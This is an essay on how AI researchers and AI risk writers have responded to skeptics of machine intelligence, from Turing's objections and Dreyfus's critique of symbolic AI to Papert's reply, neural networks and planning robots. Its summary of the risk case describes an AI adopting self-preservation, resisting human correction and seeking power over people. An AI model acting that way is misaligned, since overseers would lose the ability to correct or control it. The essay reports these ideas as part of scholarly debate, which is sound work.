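# How AI Researchers and AI Risk Writers Have Received Philosophical Skeptics of Machine Intelligence

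## What the skeptics claim and what the case for AI risk assumes

Philosophical skeptics of machine intelligence argue that computers cannot think, understand or act intelligently, or that they cannot do so by the means engineers have chosen. These arguments are about as old as the computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its typed answers from a person's, and he replied to nine objections in the same paper. Philosophers, social scientists and some AI researchers have since added more, from Hubert Dreyfus's attack on symbolic AI in 1965 to claims in the 2020s that human-level AI is mathematically impossible.

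Two groups have had reason to respond to the skeptics. AI researchers, who have worked under that name since the 1950s, build and study intelligent systems. AI risk writers argue that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and AI safety researchers look for ways to prevent one. The risk community is smaller and formed much later, though its central worry is nearly as old as the field. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, lists a 1951 text in which Turing expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and eventually take control. Almost sixty years later, *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), found that most discussion of the idea still took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the independent Singularity Institute. Academic philosophers and AI researchers had mostly not discussed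 it.

AI researchers and AI risk writers now overlap a good deal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) names the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among those worried about AI risk, and OpenAI and Anthropic among the organizations that spend money on the problem. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) cites a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would have consequences as serious as human extinction. But the two groups still have different questions about a critic's argument, since AI researchers want to know whether to build something else and risk writers want to know whether the danger goes away.

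### Symbolic AI, neural networks and language models

Symbolic AI was the dominant approach until the 1980s. A programmer writes down facts as symbols, along with explicit rules for drawing conclusions from them, and the program applies the rules. In a small example Turing sketched in 1950, a machine stores the statement that its teacher says "Do your homework now" and the statement "Everything that teacher says is true." It derives the order from these two statements and is built to carry it out. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the approach, held that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. A person can inspect every step because a person wrote every rule, but for the same reason the program can't handle cases the rules don't cover.

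A neural network has no such rules. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, each pairing an input x with a desired output y. A loss function ℓ measures how far the network's output f(x) is from y, and training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the average loss (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In their skeptical essay *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) stress that a low average loss predicts good performance later only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. They also discuss a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain as closely as one likes. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that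 training will find them.

A large language model is a large neural network that learns from text. Its developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The next token in the text is the right answer, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. To write, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually then train the model further with human ratings, or on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Many also connect it to tools such as a search engine or a programming environment, so it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

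### Three different claims

"Machines can't be intelligent" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a particular method, such as symbolic AI or ever larger language models, will not produce intelligence. It can mean that intelligence requires a body, a social world, life or consciousness. Or it can mean that no machine can ever be intelligent. Skeptics often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

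Experts still dispute the method claim for current systems, though engineering results can settle the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp that expects today's designs to reach general intelligence with enough scale, data and tools. It also describes an opposing concern about the gap between benchmark scores and robust general ability.

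Claims about what intelligence requires are harder to test, because humans are the only clear example of general intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) proposes twenty-three constraints on any general intelligence and acknowledges this weakness. The paper defends symbol grounding (the connection between a symbol and the thing it is about) and causal reasoning as necessary with some confidence, but says the evidence does not settle whether every possible general intelligence would need embodiment or social intelligence. Even if one of the requirements is real, machines may be able to meet it, as robots have bodies. A skeptic who concludes that no machine will have general intelligence therefore also needs to argue that machines cannot meet the requirement.

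Landgrebe and Smith argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible, "not merely distant or difficult", because mathematics cannot adequately model the kind of system that produces intelligence. If they are right, engineers cannot build it on computers by any method.

Turing's traffic light example shows how a skeptic can be right that written rules fall short and still be wrong about machines. Suppose a programmer writes rules telling an automated driver to stop at red and go at green, and a fault lights both lamps at once. The programmer can add a rule to stop, but that rule may cause trouble later, and Turing agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for those that arise from traffic lights. A driver that runs on written rules will therefore sooner or later meet a case it cannot handle, but it doesn't follow that no machine can drive. People have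 no complete rulebook either, yet their bodies obey laws of nature, which Turing called "laws of behaviour" to distinguish them from the rules a person can state and follow. A neural network that has learned from recordings of driving will also respond somehow to the two lamps, though no one wrote a rule for them. If it responds badly, the fault lies in its training, which the argument about rulebooks doesn't address.

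The rest of Turing's list contains much of what skeptics have said since. Some people held that thinking belongs to the immortal soul. Others hoped that machines would never think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and Turing recommended consolation for them. Some cited Gödel's theorem, which sets limits on what a formal system can prove; he replied that nobody had shown that the human intellect is free of such limits. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson demanded that a machine write a sonnet out of felt emotion. Ada Lovelace had written in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do, and Turing answered that machines surprised him all the time. Another objection was that the nervous system is continuous while a digital computer moves in discrete steps, and he replied that an interrogator could not exploit the difference. He also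 included an objection based on extrasensory perception, because he found the statistics for telepathy overwhelming.

The plainest objection on the list is that a machine will never do X, where X might be to have a sense of humor, to learn from experience or to enjoy strawberries and cream. Turing thought people reached this conclusion by induction. They had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each useless outside one narrow purpose, and assumed that all machines must be like that. This reasoning goes from the limits of existing methods to a claim of impossibility. Turing responded by asking how much of the range of possible machines anyone had seen.

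### The premises of the risk argument

The case for AI risk uses a thin notion of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses the word to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote a similar definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled from over seventy others: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Neither definition includes understanding, feeling or wisdom.

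Bostrom's orthogonality thesis builds on this notion. It holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a brilliant planner might care about nothing except the number of paperclips in the universe. Bostrom allows that a very dim system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about what is possible, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for using it to suggest that hostile AI is likely.

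The next claim is that different goals call for the same means, which Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis. Whatever an agent wants, it will usually get more of it if it continues to exist, keeps its present goals, becomes smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources. Thorstad separates three readings that writers tend to merge. The weakest is that these means would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger reading is that many intelligent agents will actually pursue them. The strongest is that agents will pursue them to the point where success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many goals too, but he does not rob banks to get it. He argues that the case for AI risk needs the strongest reading and that its defenders have not established it.

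Some versions add an intelligence explosion, an idea that the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put in its classic form. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and the better machine a better one still. The first of them would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before the proviso, which is where the risk comes in.)

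Chalmers found that the weak point in the argument for an intelligence explosion is its assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. If a 10 percent gain instead yields 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known statement of the whole argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out its steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI. The AI adopts self-preservation and the other common means to its goals, and it may improve itself far beyond human ability. When people notice it doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and by then it can outwit them.

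Not every case for AI risk assumes an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, as Thorstad presents it, rests on six premises that don't include one. They are that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; that there are strong incentives to do so; that agents with the goals people intend are much harder to build than agents that merely look good enough to deploy; that some agents of the second kind seek power over humans; that their power-seeking grows until humanity is disempowered; and that this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

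### Which premise each skeptic denies

A skeptic about a particular method denies none of these premises outright, and at most expects human-level AI to arrive later. Chalmers was such a skeptic in 2010. He thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, yet he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half and took the argument for an intelligence explosion seriously. People still misunderstand each other on this point. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained that people take the warnings to be exclusively about language models.

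How much a requirement claim weakens the case for AI risk depends on the requirement. If intelligence needs a body or a social world, engineers have more to build, and the skeptic threatens the possibility premise only by showing that they cannot build it. If it needs consciousness, the risk argument hardly changes, since a machine that plans well without being conscious could still do what risk writers fear. But if it needs common sense about what goals are for, as the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell holds, the orthogonality thesis is threatened, because an agent that intelligent would not keep pursuing a foolish goal.

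If sufficiently powerful AI systems are impossible to build, the case for AI risk loses the premise on which all its others rest. Thorstad counts Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book among the challenges to this premise. How much an impossibility claim rules out depends on what counts as a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that any algorithm can do what the brain does, but he attributes the difference to physical processes, and Chalmers replies that engineers might build devices that exploit those processes too. Some dangers also don't require general intelligence. Swoboda and colleagues describe how accidents and misuse could lead to disaster, and cite an AI system for designing medicines that was easily repurposed to generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons.

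Other critics accept that machines could match humans and deny only that an intelligence explosion would follow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sorts their objections into doubts about the assumed growth, bottlenecks such as computing power, and limits on how far a system can improve itself. These objections seriously weaken Good's argument but do not refute Carlsmith's.

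### Five receptions, and the evidence for them

A critique has *changed research* when people built or studied something because of it. It has been *turned into a problem or test* when researchers set a task based on the difficulty it raised, whether or not they accepted the critic's conclusion. Turing did this on a small scale with Jefferson's objection about sonnets. He imagined an examiner asking the machine why its poem has "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and wondered whether Jefferson would still call a string of good answers "an easy contrivance".

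Critics are more often *answered by argument*, meaning that someone disputed a premise or an inference, whether or not the answer was any good. Müller and Cannon, for instance, object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that AI could escape human control assumes a general intelligence, which they argue could also reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only the pursuit of goals already given. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that both premises require only skill at achieving goals. He argued that an agent that reflects on its goal will judge the alternatives by the goal it already has.

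In the response labeled *set aside as irrelevant*, the respondent says that the conclusion stands even if the critic is right. The philosopher John Searle argues that a program could give all the right answers without understanding anything. Bostrom, in an endnote to *Superintelligence* that Müller and Cannon quote, disagrees with Searle in two words and adds that the matter "seems irrelevant to the concerns of this book". Chalmers sets the objection aside at more length, by stipulating that intelligence is a matter of behavior.

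*Not engaged* means that no reply has been found. This label needs the most caution, because a reply may exist where nobody has looked. Critics are sometimes partly to blame for the lack of replies. Swoboda and colleagues observe that skeptics of AI risk have made their case mostly in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts, and hardly ever in scholarly papers. A critique can also change what one of the two audiences builds while the other ignores it.

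Crediting a critique with a change in research requires the strongest evidence: a citation in the work that changed, testimony from the people who did it, or a project traceable to the critic. Resemblance is not enough. AI's move from written rules to trained networks came after Dreyfus had attacked written rules, but Turing and Good had considered learning or neural machines without a skeptic's prompting. In 1950 Turing proposed programming something like a child's mind and teaching it, and remarked that the teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside. Good, writing in the year of Dreyfus's first critique, expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

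## Hubert Dreyfus and symbolic AI

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at MIT in the early 1960s when his students told him that computers had made his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. They said that researchers in Marvin Minsky's laboratory on the same campus would soon have a machine that could know and perceive by itself. The RAND Corporation, where Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked with computers, then hired Dreyfus to assess the research of Newell and Simon (Brey, *Hubert Dreyfus*, 2001). RAND released his report, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", in 1965, over Newell and Simon's objections. Dreyfus published a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972 and revised it twenty years later as *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

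Dreyfus granted that at least one information-processing device, the brain, behaves intelligently. He denied that a digital computer could do so across the range of human activity, and thought major advances would have to wait for a different kind of machine. His claim applied to digital computers in general, not only to programs that follow rules written by programmers. Because digital computers can also run neural networks, that claim could be wrong even if he was right about the limits of such rules.

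### The argument against rules

Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Dreyfus thought such predictions followed a pattern in which researchers solve a simple version of a problem, promise the full version, meet unexpected difficulties and stall. In his view, they assumed that intelligence is a continuum, so that a little of it in a machine is a first step toward a lot. Dreyfus held that intelligent activities fall into distinct kinds, that digital computers can manage only some of them, and that research was already close to that limit. He therefore compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had produced many colored solutions but no gold.

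Dreyfus traced AI researchers' confidence to four assumptions, which he said were hypotheses that they treated as axioms. The biological assumption is that the brain works like a digital computer, with neurons as on-off switches. The psychological assumption is that the mind works by applying formal rules to symbols. The epistemological assumption is that formal rules can express all knowledge, even if people don't use rules when they think. The ontological assumption is that the world consists of separate facts, each of which a symbol can represent on its own.

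Most of the argument depends on the epistemological assumption. A researcher can admit that brains are not digital and that people do not think in rules, and still hope to write rules that reproduce what people do. A reviewer of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books (1973) compared this to astronomy, where differential equations describe how planets move even though the planets do not solve them.

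Dreyfus replied that rules cannot settle how to apply rules. Brey illustrates this with the word "hot". A program might have one rule that "hot" means high in temperature and another that it means peppery. To choose between them, it needs a third rule, such as that "hot" means peppery when the text has just mentioned a spicy dish. But a spicy dish can also be hot from the oven, so the program needs a further rule for when to apply that one. The further rule will have exceptions too, and so on without end.

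A computer's circuits carry out an instruction without having to consult a rule first, so the regress stops in a machine. The argument supports only the weaker claim that no list of written rules will anticipate every context, which Turing had already conceded in the case of traffic lights.

Dreyfus thinks people escape the regress because they start from a sense of the whole situation. Brey's example is a driver who has locked the keys in the car at a supermarket. The problem is unclear at first, because the driver may want the keys, the use of the car, or only to get home before an appointment. There is also no fixed list of relevant facts, since a wire hanger in the street becomes relevant only once the driver thinks of breaking in. A chess program is given its goal and the permitted moves at the start, so its success is little evidence that a program could handle a situation like the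 driver's.

Dreyfus later described the contrast as one between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. In a study of skill from the 1980s, he and Stuart concluded that chess beginners rely on rules, such as moving the knights before the bishops, and that experts have largely stopped using them. A grandmaster remembers thousands of positions and immediately sees what to do in the current one. Common sense may be a similar skill. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which the two published in 1988, suggests that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn typical responses to typical cases without acquiring any theory of physics. If so, the theory that researchers tried to write down does not exist.

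Dreyfus also argued that intelligence needs a body, an idea he took from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. Brey finds this argument unclear. It is implausible that abstract reasoning is spread through the whole body, since people who are paralyzed or have lost limbs can still reason. It is more plausible that children build abstract thought from earlier skills of perceiving and handling things. Even if they do, one would have to show that a machine must learn the way a child does.

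### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long, angry and unfinished memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Papert accused Dreyfus of getting nearly all his facts wrong and of declaring impossible what a beginner could program. The tone is contemptuous throughout, but much of the memo consists of specific arguments.

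Dreyfus argued that any number of facts might decide a horse race, including whether the jockey has just had a fight with the owner. A machine that leaves out some of these facts will therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert agreed, but added that the same is true of any human bettor. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy," which meant proving that machines could not have unlimited, infallible intelligence and then writing as if he had shown that they could not have ordinary intelligence.

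Papert called the step from "I cannot imagine how a program would do this" to "no program can do it" the "unthinkable fallacy". Dreyfus had argued that because the meaning of each word depends on its context and the context depends on the words, a program would have to determine what every word means before it could determine what any word means. Papert responded with the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, in which each unknown also depends on the other, but anyone who has learned algebra can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Dreyfus had also claimed that a machine scanning the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, would register the lines as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs misjudged the lines in the same direction as people do.

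Papert complained above all that Dreyfus ignored quantities. Dreyfus put checkers among the activities a computer could master and chess among those it could not, partly because he argued that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. Even with only five legal moves in each position, that makes 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A machine that examined a million of them per second would need three years to choose a single move. Exhaustive search was therefore hopeless for both games, and they differed only in degree. Papert also asked why the failures of the puny machines of the 1950s should be evidence about computers with a thousand or a million times their capacity.

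The best argument in the memo is a thought experiment about a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. Onlookers who try to state its criterion will find approximate descriptions and may never find the exact one. Someone who did not know what was inside might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs." Papert argued that the program contains nothing like "if six edges are visible, then...", only low-level instructions that together produce the sorting. Dreyfus may have been right that nobody can define "game" by listing features of games, but it does not follow that no program can use the word as people do. The argument bears directly on the epistemological assumption, and it fits present-day neural networks well, since every arithmetical step in them is explicit but usually nobody can state the criterion they have learned.

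Papert's assessment of the state of the field was weaker. He wrote "There is no stagnation" and observed that Dreyfus drew most of his examples from an anthology of the earliest work. He had a point about the evidence. Dreyfus had mocked a robot for taking minutes to pick up a block, but the researchers had deliberately given it a slow electronic eye that made programs easier to modify. Papert's own examples of progress with context and ambiguity, however, were programs for algebra word problems, geometric analogies and drawings of blocks. Over the next decade, researchers hoped to enlarge and join such "microworlds" until they approached the real world. Dreyfus and Dreyfus explain that this was unlikely to work because the worlds of business or the theater are not self-contained, and each makes sense only against a background of ordinary human concerns.

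Minsky predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. In 1982 he told a reporter that AI was among the hardest problems science had ever taken on. The CYC project, the most determined attempt to write down common sense, began two years later. It set out to record over a million assertions, including that people normally wear underwear and that unsupported objects fall. Brey reports that by 2001 nobody still expected it to solve machine translation. Dreyfus, not Papert, was right about writing out common sense by hand.

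Papert also misjudged what would replace symbolic AI. He thought intelligence emerges from a large body of knowledge and operations on it, so the main obstacles were shortages of money and talented people. Besides Dreyfus, he ridiculed the "romantic" researchers at the opposite extreme, who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected machines that organize themselves. Neural networks work much like this. Papert was right that an intelligent system would have to be large, but programmers did not have to supply its knowledge piece by piece.

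### The chess game and the quarrel

Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and he twice told the story of a ten-year-old who beat one. Papert then arranged for him to play Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under his sentence about chess programs. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs and made no prediction. Papert answered that if a good program could appear within two years of that statement, it was poor evidence that computers were near the limit of what they could do.

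This is a fair reply, although the game settled very little. It showed that a program could beat one amateur, and the program did so by searching through moves, not by grasping the whole position as Dreyfus believed people do. Deep Blue's victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 was stronger evidence against the Dreyfus brothers, who had maintained that rule-based programs could become competent but never expert. Brey defends them by arguing that chess can be treated as a finite search through formal positions, whereas medicine and economics cannot. This defense limits the objection to problems like chess, but it means admitting that expertise does not always require intuition.

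The quarrel was also personal. Dreyfus accused Simon of hiding the difficulties of chess programming behind a boastful article from 1962. Papert found that the article described human subjects who followed written rules to find winning combinations. Four months after it appeared, Simon and his colleagues published a frank account of how poorly their program played. Papert also caught Dreyfus shortening a quotation from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who had admired a machine's geometry proof because it was simple enough to fit in about three lines. Dreyfus cut the sentence about the proof's simplicity and then complained that the proof was trivial.

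Simon later said he resented seeing "the RAND name attached to that garbage", and suggested that Dreyfus start making peace by recovering his sense of humor. Dreyfus recalled that his colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me." Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him in public, to show the others that shunning him "was not the way to treat a human being."

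AI researchers answered many of Dreyfus's particular claims by argument but mostly did not engage his main objection. Newell, whom Dreyfus had attacked, acknowledged this in a history of the field from the early 1980s, which the Dreyfus brothers quote. He identified Dreyfus's central claim as the impossibility of analyzing the context of human action into discrete elements, and wrote that the replies "have simply not engaged this issue". This is a little unfair to Papert, given his sealed computer.

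The reviewer in The New York Review of Books did address Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus had listed abilities that he thought problem solving required and computers could not have, such as telling the essential from the inessential and "zeroing in" on a promising approach. The reviewer thought the list confused what solving a problem consists of with the experience of solving one. Telling the essential from the inessential is part of solving a problem, so saying that machines cannot do it only restates the claim that they cannot solve the problem. If "zeroing in" means the experience of seeing a situation fall into place, a machine may well lack it, but nobody has shown that a machine needs it. The reviewer added that Dreyfus had conceded too much by allowing that people might one day build an artificial organism, because anyone who understood such an organism well enough to build it could probably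 model it on a digital computer.

### The 2014 review of AI predictions

Almost fifty years after the RAND report, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) went back to it in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They were worried about AI risk and wanted to know how far to trust forecasts about AI, since warnings of catastrophe are themselves forecasts. The paper came out of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which Bostrom directed.

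Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, compiled by two people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates beyond 2100. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were made. Armstrong and colleagues had expected something like this, because experts tend to judge well when they get quick feedback, and AI forecasters get almost none.

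Dreyfus gave no date, so the database contains nothing directly about him. He is the subject of one of five case studies. The others cover the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field, John Searle's Chinese room, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts and a paper by Steve Omohundro on the drives of AI systems. Each case study identifies claims that events could prove false, examines unstated assumptions and assesses how reliable the forecast should have seemed at the time.

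They judged Dreyfus "not only often right, but right for the right reasons". He had foreseen that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and had correctly identified ambiguity, context and unconscious processing as the sources of trouble. But he took his claims too far when he wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do and that progress would in the long run require non-digital machines. By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess, produce understandable translations of most passages and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

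Armstrong and colleagues were most interested in how hard it would have been to foresee that Dreyfus would be more accurate than the Dartmouth organizers. The organizers were the leading experts of their day and had a careful plan, but they were badly wrong. Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts on his own authority, so a sensible reader in 1965 had good grounds to dismiss him, though doing so would have been a mistake. Armstrong and colleagues recommended that everyone be less certain, not that people believe outsiders, who are usually wrong. They also thought the researchers of 1965 should at least have begun to watch for the cycle of success, excitement and stalling that Dreyfus described.

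The verdict is perhaps too generous. A critic who expects computers to fail at every hard task will look prescient as long as progress is slow, and it takes a longer record to tell insight from steady pessimism. The claim that Dreyfus had the right reasons is meant to answer this objection, but it depends on the authors' reading of his paper many years later. They count his apparent knowledge of the field in his favor without discussing Papert's complaint that his examples were out of date. Even so, these were people who feared powerful AI, and they gave a famous skeptic of AI considerable credit. They treated Dreyfus as a lesson in forecasting and did not ask whether his view of intelligence weakened the case for AI risk.

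### Did Dreyfus change the course of AI?

The history that Dreyfus and his brother wrote in 1988 gives little support for crediting him with AI's eventual move from written rules to learning. In their account, research on neural networks took its inspiration from neuroscience rather than philosophy. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together. Frank Rosenblatt built on this idea, and by 1956 he had trained a simple network, the perceptron, to sort patterns. Before the RAND report appeared, Rosenblatt had also argued against starting from rules, on the grounds that it is easier to specify a physical system and study how it behaves than to specify intelligent behavior and then design a system to produce it.

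The report also did not protect Rosenblatt's approach from Minsky and Papert's criticism. In 1969 they published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks without any hidden layer between input and output. They proved that such networks need impractically large resources for some simple tasks, such as telling whether the number of active points in an image is odd or even. The proofs did not cover networks with more layers, but Minsky and Papert added an "intuitive judgment" that extending the work to those networks would be sterile. By 1970, according to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, only a few poorly funded groups still worked on networks. Papert, one of Dreyfus's fiercest critics, had thus helped to turn researchers away from the alternative to rules while Dreyfus's attack on rules was circulating widely.

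When neural networks returned in the 1980s, their leading advocates, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland, paid tribute to Rosenblatt. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus say that AI researchers ignored Hubert's warning. The historian Daniel Crevier, whom Armstrong and colleagues quote, thought that researchers might have acted on some of Hubert's comments much earlier if he had made them less aggressively. Brey, however, writes that many influential AI researchers took the critique to heart and developed its ideas in their own work. The brothers' clearest example is Terry Winograd, who built the microworld program SHRDLU, lost faith in the approach and began teaching Heidegger's philosophy to computer science students at Stanford. This is evidence that Hubert influenced Winograd, but it does not connect him with neural networks.

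Dreyfus foresaw that written rules would fail to capture common sense, but in 1965 he looked to non-digital machines for progress and so missed the approach that would succeed.

### Do neural networks vindicate Dreyfus?

By 2007 Dreyfus thought the defenders of symbolic AI had given up. "I figure I won," he said. Those who see neural networks as his vindication have a good case, because the knowledge in a trained network lies in the strengths of its connections and looks more like a skill than a theory. Dreyfus and Dreyfus pointed to a network in which Hinton had stored the relations in a family. A few of its units roughly matched features people use to describe families, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing that has a name.

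Others think the same networks refute Dreyfus, because they run on digital computers and do what he said such computers could not. One example is the problem of "hot", which most current language models handle with a mechanism called attention. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for each word, and another list called a key for each word it can look back on. It multiplies the query with each key to get a relevance score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. In "the salsa was hot", suppose "salsa" scores 2 for relevance to "hot", and "the" and "was" score 0. Each weight is e raised to the word's score, divided by the sum of those powers for all three words, so "salsa" gets about 79 percent and the other two just under 11 percent each. The model mixes information from the earlier words into its representation of "hot" in these proportions, and repeats the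 process over many layers. Training sets the numbers behind the queries and keys, so programmers don't have to write a rule about spicy dishes or further rules for its exceptions.

Dreyfus's argument that programmers could not write down common sense has held up well, but his critics were right to reject his conclusion that digital computers would therefore lack it. The argument does not support the conclusion because a machine can follow exact instructions at one level and have no statable rules at the level where people describe what it does, as Papert had already shown with his sealed computer.

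Dreyfus welcomed the return of neural networks but did not regard it as his triumph. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart approved of networks because they did not presuppose a theory of every domain, but added that they might simply be getting "a deserved chance to fail". The brothers doubted networks' ability to generalize. A network that has learned from examples must treat new cases as the same type, but any set of examples is compatible with many types. Designers can restrict the options in advance, but then the network generalizes sensibly only because of what they built into it. The brothers suspected that to generalize as people do, a network might need the size and structure of a human brain, along with human needs and emotions and a body that can be hurt.

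The problem is real, but the forecast now looks wrong, because language models handle an enormous range of unfamiliar requests without a humanlike body or childhood. In Brey's summary of the argument, a network able to generalize like a brain would need millions of processing units rather than dozens or hundreds, which seemed impractical in 2001. Models have since grown to hundreds of billions of adjustable weights. Papert's complaint that Dreyfus had no feeling for quantities turned out to apply to his argument about networks too. A defender can still say that the models get their common sense from text written by people with bodies. That may well be true, but it also means that a machine can acquire a good deal of common sense from text.

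In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) defends a Heideggerian version of Dreyfus's critique while conceding that history proved him partly wrong about the engineering. Shakeri reports that AI practitioners often dismiss Dreyfus because they no longer use rules, and accepts that attention seems to have solved the mechanical problem of picking out what is relevant. Shakeri argues that the critique survives because a network reduces relevance to a calculation of closeness between lists of numbers, and nothing matters to it. On this view, a network can handle uncertainty, by giving one reading of a sentence 60 percent and another 40, but it cannot handle ambiguity, meaning a situation that calls for commitment. It also lacks what Heidegger called care, so it cannot question whether optimizing is the right thing to do at all.

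This position is harder to refute than Dreyfus's because it concerns what a machine is really doing when it performs a task, which no performance can settle. The reviewer's 1973 objection also applies here, since a machine may lack the human experience of caring but not need it to do the work. Shakeri's last claim is bolder because people could in principle test it. A system that never questioned its goals would behave differently from one that did. If a model objected that a task called for something other than optimization, and gave good reasons, Shakeri would have to say either that the claim was false or that the model did not really mean its objection.

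## Situated action and robots without plans

In the early 1980s, most AI researchers assumed that acting intelligently meant making a plan and then carrying it out. Much of this picture came from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, a 1960 book by George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, which divides a morning into dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, and each of these into smaller steps. Critics answered with situated cognition, the view that intelligent action depends on its surroundings and social setting, not only on inner plans. Some of these critics worked in AI and wrote programs to demonstrate their ideas, which gives them a better claim than Dreyfus to have changed research.

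### Robots that planned

*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks 1991) describes how planning worked in Shakey, a robot that researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s, and in similar machines. The robot sensed its surroundings and built a model of them. A planning program then worked out a series of actions using only the model and passed them to the robot to carry out.

These robots were extremely slow, even with the most powerful computers available and rooms specially arranged for them. They also needed their surroundings to stay still. Shakey's experimenters sometimes had a "gremlin" secretly move a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. A Stanford robot called the CART failed because shadows shifted as the sun moved, which threw off its estimate of its position.

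David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT's AI laboratory, proved that planning also had a problem that faster computers would not solve. His paper "Planning for Conjunctive Goals" (1987) dealt with planners that leave the order of steps open for as long as possible. Such a planner has to check that it will achieve its goal whatever order the steps end up in. Chapman found a quick way to check this when each action always has the same effects. The check becomes NP-hard when an action's effects can depend on the situation, as when flipping a switch turns a lamp on or off depending on its current state. Nobody knows a method for NP-hard checks whose running time stays manageable in the worst case as plans get longer. Ten steps can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and twenty steps in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

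He also showed that one can rewrite any computer program as a planning problem if the size of the situation is unlimited. No general method can determine whether a given program will ever stop, so none can determine whether a plan exists for a given planning problem.

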